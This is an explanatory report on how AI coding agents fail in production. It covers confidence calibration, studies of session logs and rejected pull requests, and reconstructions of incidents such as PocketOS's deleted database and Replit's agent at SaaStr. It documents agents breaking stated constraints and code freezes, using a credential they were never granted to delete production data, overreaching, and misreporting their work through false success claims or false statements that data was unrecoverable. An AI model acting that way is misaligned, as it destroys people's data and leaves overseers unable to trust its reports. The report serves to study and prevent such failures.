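# Why AI coding tools and agents fail in production without warning

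## Agents, production failures and the warnings a model could give

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from large amounts of text, to continue or answer the text people give it. Code is also text, and developers use these models to write it in two main ways. A coding assistant suggests or edits code while a developer directs each step. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over several steps by calling tools, which let it run commands, change files or alter database records. Agents are most common in software development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls made through its public programming interface. In a later report on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic said that the share of projects on the code-hosting site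 GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

In an invented example, customers of an online shop report that they cannot log in after resetting their passwords. A developer tells an agent to fix the login error and deploy the fix. The agent reads the error log, finds the function that compares passwords, changes two lines and runs the project's tests, which pass. It releases the new version and reports that login works again. One complete attempt like this, with all its steps, is called a run. An hour later, customers who opened their accounts before 2019 cannot log in, because the shop stores their passwords in an older format that the new code does not recognise.

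A model only produces text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, turns text such as "run the tests" into commands on a real machine and gives the model tools, instructions, memory and permissions. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* counts the configuration as part of the harness too. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The shop's harness allowed the agent to release code without a second person's approval. It also showed the developer only the closing message of the run, so the developer would not see a doubt that the model wrote halfway through.

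Production is the live system that real users or a business depend on, as opposed to a test copy. The shop's test copy held only a few dozen made-up accounts, all of them new. In *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones*, Chaney (2026) interviewed Suman Debnath of the infrastructure company Crusoe, who blames this sort of gap between test conditions and real use when agents that impressed in demonstrations fail in production. The user in a demonstration asks for a meeting at 3 p.m., while a real user wants one next week, but not on Tuesday, with colleagues in other time zones. Debnath also calculates that if each step has a 10% chance of going wrong, a seven-step job succeeds only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). That assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier error. Agents do catch some of their own errors by running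 tests, but only in cases the tests cover, and no test at the shop covered an old account.

### Three moments for a warning

A warning is any statement by the model, before, during or after the work, that it may fail or has failed. Developers also call this "flagging" a problem. The shop's agent had three chances to give a warning.

Before starting, the model could have warned that login code affects every customer and that the test accounts might not resemble the real ones. A warning is easiest to act on at this stage because nobody has changed anything yet, but the model also has the least information. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents at this stage to estimate their chances of success. The agents could read the task and the existing code but could not run anything.

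An agent can stop during a task to ask the user a question. Anthropic analyzed half a million completed turns in Claude Code and classified why the agent stopped. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. It asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent may therefore have some awareness of difficulty, although Anthropic cautions that it may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Asking which approach to take is also a weaker warning than saying that an approach may fail.

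An agent's last chance to warn the developer is its final report. At the shop, the release was part of the task, so the report came after the release. If the agent had written "I have not tested accounts from before 2019", the developer could have undone the release, but some customers would already have encountered the error. If the developer had asked for the fix first and the deployment separately, the same warning would have come before the release.

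An agent's final report can also be wrong about what happened. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A state check tests the database, files or service after the run, independently of what the agent says. A run is a false success when the agent says the task is done but the state of the system shows that it is not. If the run fails and the agent says so or hands the task over, it is an honest failure.

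Kaddour and colleagues open their paper with a case much like the shop's, a faulty authentication service. The estimated chance of success is 72% before any work, 78% partway through and 92% once the patch is written. Another agent, told to look for bugs, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails. All these estimates came from agents built on the same model as the agent that did the work, and they were given only because someone asked for them. A developer who just types an instruction and waits for the result may never see an estimate.

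### Four reasons for silence

The shop's developer might complain that the agent gave no warning. At least four different sequences of events during the run could explain that complaint, and they need different fixes.

The model may have had no sign of trouble, because every test account was new, the code never mentioned an older password format, and all the tests passed. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call the equivalent errors in question-answering "honest mistakes": the model is confident but wrong, and has no internal signal that the answer is doubtful. They cite work in which researchers trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but the habit did not carry over to factual errors. They explain that training cannot make a model report an error it does not internally represent. They are writing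 about factual questions answered without tools, whereas an agent can often look for evidence it lacks. The practical lesson still applies to the shop, where telling the agent to be more candid would not have helped, but adding one old account to the test database might have exposed the error.

In another version of the run, the model sees a warning sign but misreads it. Suppose one test did use an old account and failed, and the agent blamed an unreliable test. Kaddour and colleagues describe two real cases of misread evidence from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. One task concerned a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. An agent that had seen only the task and the code estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing a setting's exact name. An agent that reviewed the finished patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch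 failed. In the other case, from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, a reviewer gave 85% to a one-line change that added a field to a list. A second reviewer, with access to the same code and instructions to find problems, read further, saw that a later function would drop the field, and gave 25%. That patch also failed.

A model may also identify a problem and leave it out of its report. The agent at the shop might have written in its working notes that it had no access to the old accounts and could not test them, and then reported that login was fixed. "Knew" is a loose word for a model, but here it can mean something checkable, that the record of the run contains the problem in the model's own words and the final report does not. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two of the company's models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle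 that stops the work. More tests would not help much here, because the agent had already found the gap. The developer needed the working notes, or a harness that compared them with the report.

Finally, the agent may have given a warning that nobody read or asked about. The caveat about old accounts may have been in the sixth paragraph of the report, or an automatic pipeline may have released the code before anyone opened the report. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts in which Claude Code asks permission to run a command. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one, and 143 refused it. About 17% of testers refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts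 with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. Permission prompts also come from the harness and don't express the model's own doubts. Still, the figures suggest that people pay less attention as prompts repeat. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so a caveat in a plan is probably more likely to be read than one attached to the sixtieth prompt.

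### Calibration and discrimination

A developer who does ask for a confidence score still has to know how reliable it is, which depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so if a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% succeed. Discrimination is how well the score ranks successes above failures, whatever its average level.

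All the numbers in this table are invented. The shop gives the same ten repairs to three agents, and each agent states its chance of success before each repair. Each agent completes six, so the base rate, the share of tasks of a given kind that an agent completes, is 60% for all three.

| Agent | Confidence on the six successes | Confidence on the four failures | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
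| A | 60% on all six | 60% on all four | 60% | 0.50 |
| B | 95% on all six | 90% on all four | 93% | 1.00 |
| C | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three | 60% | 0.71 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated because it reports 60% confidence in every repair and 60% of the repairs work. But its confidence is useless for picking out failures. The four bad repairs have the same score as the six good ones, so any cut-off the shop chooses will stop all ten or none. Yona and colleagues use the same figure, a constant 0.6 that is right 60% of the time, to show that calibration does not imply discrimination.

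Agent B has the opposite fault. Its average confidence is 33 points too high, and a developer who took "90%" at face value would release four broken repairs. But B gave every failed repair a lower confidence than every successful one. Once the shop has seen enough of B's record to notice this, it can hold back any repair rated under 95% and catch all four failures.

The last column measures discrimination. AUROC is the chance that a random success is scored above a random failure, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. All of agent A's pairs are ties, which gives 12 out of 24, or 0.5. For agent C, the success has the higher score in 12 pairs, the scores are equal in 10, and the failure has the higher score in 2, which gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71. C is also calibrated, since four of the five repairs it put at 80% worked,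 as did two of the five it put at 40%. If the shop sends every repair marked 40% to a human, it catches three of the four failures, delays two good repairs and releases one bad one.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an inflated scale doesn't affect it. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for that reason, since models often state their confidence on a badly fitting scale. A bad scale is easier to fix than a bad order. Kaddour and colleagues, who found overconfidence in every model they tested, took the estimates that GPT-5.2-Codex gave after seeing finished patches and rescaled them to fit the known results. The typical gap between stated and actual success fell to 0.01. Their AUROC stayed at 0.58, because this kind of rescaling doesn't change the order, so the corrected model was much like agent A. The 0.58 is itself uncertain.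 Even with 100 tasks, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes pure guessing, so the shop would learn almost nothing from ten real repairs.

A score that poorly separates correct answers from wrong ones can stop most failures only by also stopping a lot of good work. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of factual questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means losing 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. Most of the published AUROC values they gathered for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses would differ for code, but the shop faces the same trade-off.

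### The selection effect

Now suppose that an agent's warnings are good and that developers act on them. Without the warnings, the agent would cause 100 production failures in a year. It warns of 80, and developers stop all 80 before release. The other 20 reach production without a warning. A developer who reviews the year's incidents will truthfully say that the agent gave no warning before any of them.

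People would give the same accounts of a much worse agent, one that warns of only 10 failures in 100. The invented figures below also show what happens when people heed only half of the warnings.

| Warned of, per 100 failures | Warnings heeded | Failures reaching production | Of these, without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | all | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| 10 | all | 90 | 90 (100%) |
| 80 | half | 60 | 20 (33%) |
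| 10 | half | 95 | 90 (95%) |

If an agent warns of a share *w* of potential failures, people heed a share *h* of those warnings, and each heeded warning prevents a failure, then the share of production failures that are silent (come without warning) is (1 − *w*) / (1 − *wh*). When people heed every warning, this share is 1 for any agent that misses at least one failure, however many others it warns of. A high share of silent failures in production may therefore mean that the agent rarely warns, or that its users listen. A team that has had 20 silent failures also cannot tell from that count whether the agent warned of 80 others or of none.

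Medical prediction models have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When it predicts high risk, staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The paper calls this becoming a victim of one's own success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* also concludes that worse discrimination after a model goes into use may be a sign that using it did some good.

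Reports from production therefore cannot show how often agents warn, though they can show that silent failures happen. A detailed report can also show which of the four histories lies behind a particular case. Estimating *w* requires counting the runs that never shipped. This is difficult because when a developer stops a run after a warning, nobody learns whether it would have failed. In a real shop, some of the warnings behind the 80 stopped runs would have been false alarms. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording every warning as the agent makes it, letting the run finish in a test copy regardless, and then checking the state of the system.

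## Sorting the failures seen in real coding sessions

Controlled tests can measure how often an agent warns, but the session logs that developers publish are better evidence of what goes wrong in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) analyzes 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 public repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). Most of the logs came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories. The other 5,785 sessions came from an early release of a collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026). The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. Developers worked inside a code editor such as Cursor in about three-fifths of them and with a command-line agent such as Claude Code in the rest.

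### From chat logs to labeled episodes

Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the log. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each whole session, because a complaint in message 8 may make sense only to a reader who has seen an instruction in message 3. The model wrote a short account of each breakdown and attached quotations from the session.

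This produced 29,896 candidate episodes, many of them wrong. When the researchers read 100 by hand, they found two recurring errors. Sometimes the model flagged behavior that the developer had accepted. At other times it reported that the agent had not done something when the log could not have shown it, since many tools keep commands and file changes outside the chat. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 check each candidate against its quotations, using a list of eight grounds for rejection. This second pass kept 16,118 episodes, or 53.9%. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions, where the average completeness score was 1.77 out of 2.

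GPT-5.4 also labeled every episode by form, cause, damage and resolution. To test the labels, two researchers separately labeled about 100 episodes, settled their disagreements and compared their final labels with the model's. Labels for where the damage occurred and which person or agent resolved it apply to few episodes, so the researchers tested them on only 29 and 34 episodes, respectively.

| Label | The two researchers agreed | The model matched their settled label |
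|---|---|---|
| Form | 79% | 84% |
| Cause | 65% | 72% |
| Severity of damage | 71% | 64% |
| Place of damage | 76% | 86% |
| Whether resolved | 92% | 96% |
| Who resolved it | 85% | 88% |

Cause and severity are the least reliable labels. Two people using the same codebook disagreed about the cause in a third of cases, so a better model would probably not help much.

### The seven forms

About 30% of episodes have more than one form, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

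| Form | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Execution error | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

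A violated constraint is a rule that the developer stated and the agent broke. Developers told agents to mark a task as done only after approval, but the agents kept marking tasks as done themselves. One developer asked for a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration. The model attributed 74% of these episodes to "instruction-following failure". The codebook limits that cause to cases where an agent broke a clear instruction for no visible reason, so it explains little beyond the fact that a constraint was violated.

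When an agent misreads intent, the request was usually ambiguous. For example, a developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination, and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page.

Inaccurate self-reporting is the form closest to a false success. One developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that "task 211" was complete and the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried to add an IP address, it caused an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed. This form also includes agents reporting steps they never took or overstating how much they checked. Of the causes assigned to it, 48% were labeled "cannot determine". The logs show the claim and the later failure, but often not what evidence the agent had when it made the claim,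 so the study can't show how many of these agents had no sign of trouble and how many left a known problem out of the report.

In a faulty implementation, the agent attempts the right task but gets the code wrong. One agent, asked for more thorough tests, added a test that expected a function to return the year 1961 when it returned 1936. In a wrong diagnosis, the agent misidentifies the cause of a problem. A developer pasted in a build failure that named several files, and the agent replied that those files didn't exist in the project and blamed old settings, but the next build failed on the same files.

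Overreach means doing something that nobody asked for. In one episode, a developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape, and the agent changed the shape of the whole presentation, which the developer had wanted in landscape. This episode also counts as misread intent, as do 39% of overreach episodes. Execution errors are mistakes in operating the machine, such as joining two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell does not accept.

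### Damage and correction

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 1,361 episodes (8.44%) caused damage that was easy to reverse, usually to the code the developer was working on. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in 5 of those the damage reached systems outside the project. In one, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent changed the configuration of the company's cloud account service, which caused the service to rebuild its user store and erased the existing users' data. The agent then proposed a change that would have deleted the store again.

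The figure of 11 is approximate, because the model's severity label matched the researchers' in only 64% of test cases. When Tang and colleagues repeated the whole analysis on 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes, so it does seem rare in these logs. But the logs end when the conversation ends, so they would not show a fault that reached customers a week later. For example, the written account of task 211 describes the missing column as a defect that would affect production, yet the episode's damage label is lost effort only.

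Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) have a visible resolution, probably because developers report what is broken and move on once it works. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 5.52% the developer took over. In 2.99%, about 45 episodes, the agent corrected itself unprompted.

The 3% figure understates how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the dataset leaves out errors that an agent notices and repairs before anyone complains. The project's history doesn't record these repairs either, so *Between the Commits* (2026) searched raw Claude Code transcripts for bugs that failing tests had exposed and the agent had fixed before saving the code. Agents correct themselves more often after execution errors, since a bad command usually returns an error at once. Of the execution errors with a visible resolution, agents fixed about a fifth unprompted.

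### Editors and command lines

Tang and colleagues found 0.132 breakdowns per user message in editor sessions and 0.051 in command-line sessions. Violated constraints make up a third of the editor breakdowns and half of the command-line ones. Multiplying each share by its rate gives roughly 4 violated constraints per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line. However, users often assign more work in a single command-line message, so the two rates don't cover the same amount of work.

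The damage differs more clearly between the command line and editors. Of the command-line episodes that damaged something, 31% affected other parts of the project, such as its version history, and 8% affected outside systems, compared with 13% and 2% in editors. Command-line agents more often deploy software and call outside services, so their mistakes can spread further. Developers also used different agents for different tasks in the two settings, and the researchers warn against attributing the contrast to the interface. The contrast also appears within the SpecStory data alone, where violated constraints account for 45% of command-line episodes.

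### Fewer breakdowns, different breakdowns

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of breakdowns fell by about 0.8 per 100 user messages each month. Faulty implementations, wrong diagnoses and overreach came to make up a smaller share of breakdowns, while violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a larger share.

Inaccurate reports can become less frequent even as their share of breakdowns grows, if the total number of breakdowns falls enough. Suppose breakdowns halve from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share of inaccurate reports rises from 20% to 30%. The developer then sees 1.5 inaccurate reports per 100 messages instead of 2.

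The evidence is also stronger for the rise in violated constraints than for the rise in inaccurate self-reports. The share of violated constraints rose significantly in editor sessions and in command-line sessions separately. The share of inaccurate self-reports rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. Inaccurate reports are more common in command-line sessions, which made up a larger share of sessions in the later months, so this shift may explain part of the overall rise. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more readily than honest reporting, but they cannot test that with their logs.

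### Failures that nobody objected to

The study relies on developers' objections to identify failures, so it largely misses the ones that concern developers most. If a developer doesn't notice that an agent broke something, or notices and quietly fixes it, there is no complaint to find. Problems that the agent announced itself are mostly missing too, because the developer had nothing to correct. The 16,118 episodes therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents fail or how often they warn.

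Research on ordinary chatbots gives some idea of how many failures a count based on user objections can miss. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found a failure in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. Many of the conversations consisted of a single question, so a better comparison for coding sessions is the 50% figure for failed conversations in which the user wrote more than once. Developers may notice more failures than chatbot users do because they can run the code. But *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 benchmark runs by command-line agents, found that failures often stay hidden until recovery is impossible.

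The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as an objection. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users pushed back in about 46% of their messages, roughly nine times the breakdown rate that Tang and colleagues report for command-line sessions. Yet most of Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions came from an earlier release of the same collection. Baumann and colleagues classify each message separately and count a change of mind ("forget that approach, try Y") as pushback. Tang and colleagues require evidence that the agent departed from what the developer wanted, and they can group several complaints into one episode. A finding that users object to "half of all turns" therefore does not mean that half of the agent's work fails.

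Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns in these sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

### How much agent code developers keep

Developers also judge an agent's work by what they keep. The September 2026 release of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories whose developers agreed to publish their logs. Baumann and colleagues could clearly link 48% of the sessions to a commit, a version saved to the project's history. For those sessions, they replayed every edit the agents made and compared the result with what the developer committed. 59.4% of the lines the agents wrote survived. Developers deleted about 30%, and agents rewrote most of the rest.

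The figure for the April release was 44.3%. Agents may have improved in the meantime, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Whether code survives is an imperfect measure of its quality. Developers may delete code that works because they only wanted an experiment, and the code they keep may still have faults. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that developers may check less when vibe coding. Results from an automatic security scanner give some support to that explanation. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in shared ones. Across all commits, a third of the findings came from a single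 rule about automation settings.

Sessions that went very badly are likely to be missing. If a developer abandons the agent's output entirely, the logging tool never publishes the session, so survival looks better than it is. *AgentLogs* (2026) could help fill this gap because it covers 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent on public projects, whatever their outcome and without asking developers to opt in.

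### Why projects reject agents' changes

On GitHub, an agent can submit its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers either merge or close. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Maintainers merged 71.48% of them, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex. Merge rates were highest for documentation changes (84%) and lowest for bug fixes (64%) and performance improvements (55%).

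Four teams read samples of rejected pull requests and found many reasons for rejection other than failure. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600, but 38 were no longer accessible. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) and *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) cover only bug fixes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers only pull requests that were in popular projects and had a comment from a person.

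| Study | Rejected changes sampled | Faulty code or failed checks | Largest other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 22% | No meaningful human review (38%) |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | 39% | Another change had solved the problem (22%) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 17% | No clear reason (49%) |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | No visible reason (33%) |

The third column combines each team's own categories, which don't match exactly. But in all four samples, reviewers visibly rejected the code for technical faults in fewer than 40% of cases. Some of the unexplained rejections may also have been for bad code, so these figures are closer to a minimum than an estimate.

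Reported rejection rates vary just as much with which fixes a study counts. Abujadallah and colleagues report that maintainers rejected 46.41% of agents' fixes, while Alam and colleagues report 26.1%. Both use the same dataset and count 1,497 rejected fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. Abujadallah and colleagues exclude pull requests that are still open, and they exclude Codex because they could not reliably identify its contribution. Alam and colleagues include open pull requests in their total, along with 4,338 fixes by Codex, of which maintainers rejected only 14%.

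Merging doesn't prove success either. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and found that reviewers had requested or made changes in 15.4%, while 79.1% were merged with no visible feedback. None of the four studies has a category for whether the agent raised a doubt when it submitted the change.

### Sorting one's own failures

A team can adapt the codebook that Tang and colleagues used, and can also include the cases that public logs leave out.

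1. Write one record for each breakdown, with the exact instruction, what the agent did, and the evidence that it went wrong. Include problems that the agent announced and problems that a test or reviewer caught.
2. Choose the form. If the agent broke a stated rule, record a violated constraint; if it filled a gap in the request wrongly, misread intent; if it did something nobody asked for, overreach. If the task was right, decide whether the error lay in the agent's understanding of the project, in the code or in a command. Add inaccurate self-reporting as a second form if the agent's account of its work was wrong.
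3. Give a cause only if the record supports it. Useful ones are a vague request, acting before looking at the project, and losing track of an earlier decision. Otherwise write "cannot determine".
4. Record the worst damage, from lost effort through reversible damage to damage that is hard to reverse, and where it occurred: the code in hand, the rest of the project, the machine's settings or an outside system. Update this if customers report something later.
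5. Record who noticed first, whether that was the agent, a test, a reviewer, the developer or a customer. Then search the whole run for any earlier warning and note where it appeared.
6. Have a second person label a sample without seeing the first set of labels, and expect the most disagreement over causes. Keep a count of all runs, including successful ones, so that the failures have a denominator.

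The failure that kept the online shop's older customers from logging in takes the form of a faulty implementation with an inaccurate self-report, since the agent said that login worked again. Its cause is classed as "cannot determine" unless the record shows that the agent could have looked up the older password format and did not. The damage reached a live system, where customers were the first to notice it, and was easy to reverse by undoing the release.

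## Reconstructing an incident from the published accounts

The cause of a failure is hard to establish even from a full chat log, and the public rarely gets a full log of the best-known incidents. It usually gets a post by the owner, a reply from a supplier, some press articles and a few screenshots of an agent apologizing. A reader can still learn a lot by taking these in a fixed order:

1. Build a timeline in which every entry has a time and a source.
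2. Note what kind of evidence supports each entry. A command that both sides have printed is stronger than the owner's memory of the session, which is usually stronger than the agent's explanation afterward.
3. Mark each moment when the agent could have given a warning.
4. Go through the permissions and backups, and ask which of them could have prevented or reduced the harm.

### PocketOS, April 2026

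PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the PocketOS production database. The fullest account is a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway on its blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

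Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. This volume held production data. To delete it, the agent needed an API token, a key that lets a program give instructions to Railway, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage its web domains.

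Published accounts give different dates for the incident. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which implies Saturday, April 25. But Crane posted that Saturday that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", which makes the date Friday, April 24. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives April 24. Leib may have confused the date of the post with the date of the event.

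| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, April 24, afternoon | A credential failed while the agent was working in staging | Crane's account only |
| Same session | The agent found a token on the user's machine | Crane and Railway agree |
| Same session | It sent Railway one request to delete a volume | Both printed the command |
| About nine seconds | The volume was gone and its backups no longer appeared | Both agree on the loss; the nine seconds come from Crane |
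| Within ten minutes | Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X | Crane's account |
| Saturday, April 25 | PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup | Crane's account |
| Sunday, April 26 | Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data | Crane, as quoted by Leib |
| Tuesday, April 28 | Railway described the recovery and its changes | Railway's blog |

On Saturday Crane believed that three months of reservations and new customers were lost. People were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The loss was temporary. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back with "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Crane confirmed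 the recovery but didn't say how much data was recovered, and neither side published a count of records. PocketOS probably got everything back after about two days. Railway's figure of 30 minutes counts from when its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connected with Crane, not from the deletion.

Railway and Crane still disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited powers. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says some were limited to a workspace or to a single project and environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both agree that this token could reach everything in the account.

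Cursor's side is missing. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and ABC News had asked both for comment.

### Where the agent could have warned

When the credential failed, the agent could have stopped, said that it lacked access, and asked what to do, as Claude Code often does in ordinary sessions. It could also have stopped when it found the token, since nobody had given it to the agent for this job. Just before the deletion, it could have told Crane it was relying on the assumption that the volume belonged only to staging, and Crane could have quickly corrected it.

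Crane published what the agent wrote after the deletion but not what it wrote before, so readers can't tell whether the agent saw no danger or expressed a doubt that nobody read. Crane also does not say whether Cursor was set to run commands without asking. When another customer reported a similar loss on Cursor's forum, in *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, the company asked for the conversation's ID, the exact command and the auto-run setting at the time. Outsiders could answer most of the open questions about PocketOS if they had its conversation with the agent and its auto-run setting.

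### Which barrier would have limited the harm

Delayed deletion is the clearest case. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. If that window had covered the API on April 24, Crane could have reversed the deletion within minutes of noticing it.

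A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes project tokens that limit where a program can act, but mentions no limit on what it can do there. PocketOS needed its token to manage domains, presumably for its live service, so a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the volume. Keeping the token off the machine where the agent worked would have been safer.

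An agent can type "DELETE" into a confirmation box as easily as a person can, so Crane asks for approval by a separate route, such as a text message. Approval inside the editor would have worked only if the developer had noticed that the long identifier in the command belonged to production. Cursor's other protections have gaps too. Its protection for outside files covers the editing tools but not terminal commands, according to a reply in *Critical incident*, a forum thread about a different deletion.

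How long the harm lasts depends on whether the owner can find and restore a backup. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and after the deletion Crane could find no backup less than three months old. Railway also kept disaster copies at another site, but Crane evidently did not know about them, so they were of little use on Saturday morning with customers at the counter. Railway has since added a command for restoring a database to an earlier moment. According to Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026), the command puts the restored copy in a separate service and leaves the source database unchanged, so a mistaken restore should not cause a second loss.

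Guardrails, the product Railway promoted in its reply, would not have stopped this deletion because its two policies at the time restricted public domains and public network connections.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent part of July 2025 building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit and posting about it. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that Lemkin had declared, Fortune (2025) reported. The freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin later wrote that users had no way to enforce a freeze, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

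The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, making a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, impossible. On July 19 Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked the proper internal documentation, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*.

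The agent's false claim that the data could not be recovered made the damage look worse than it was, whereas most inaccurate reports by agents make the work look better. It could have caused further harm if Lemkin had given up on the data. Such a claim needs the same check as a claim that the work is done, and Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such statements.

Lemkin did not publish the full prompts or sequence of events, so the timeline has larger gaps than the one for PocketOS. The missing safeguard is easier to identify, because nothing stopped an agent working on development from writing to the production database. Masad called that unacceptable. Replit began separating the development and production databases automatically, and its *Data recovery* guide now describes a separate recovery method for each.

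### DataTalks.Club and Amazon's Kiro

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data courses. While moving another website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), he let Claude Code operate Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from written instructions. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. According to a retelling on BestHub, the work had created duplicate resources, and when Grigorev asked Claude to remove them, it suggested Terraform's "destroy" command, which he approved. The command removed the duplicates and the entire production system.

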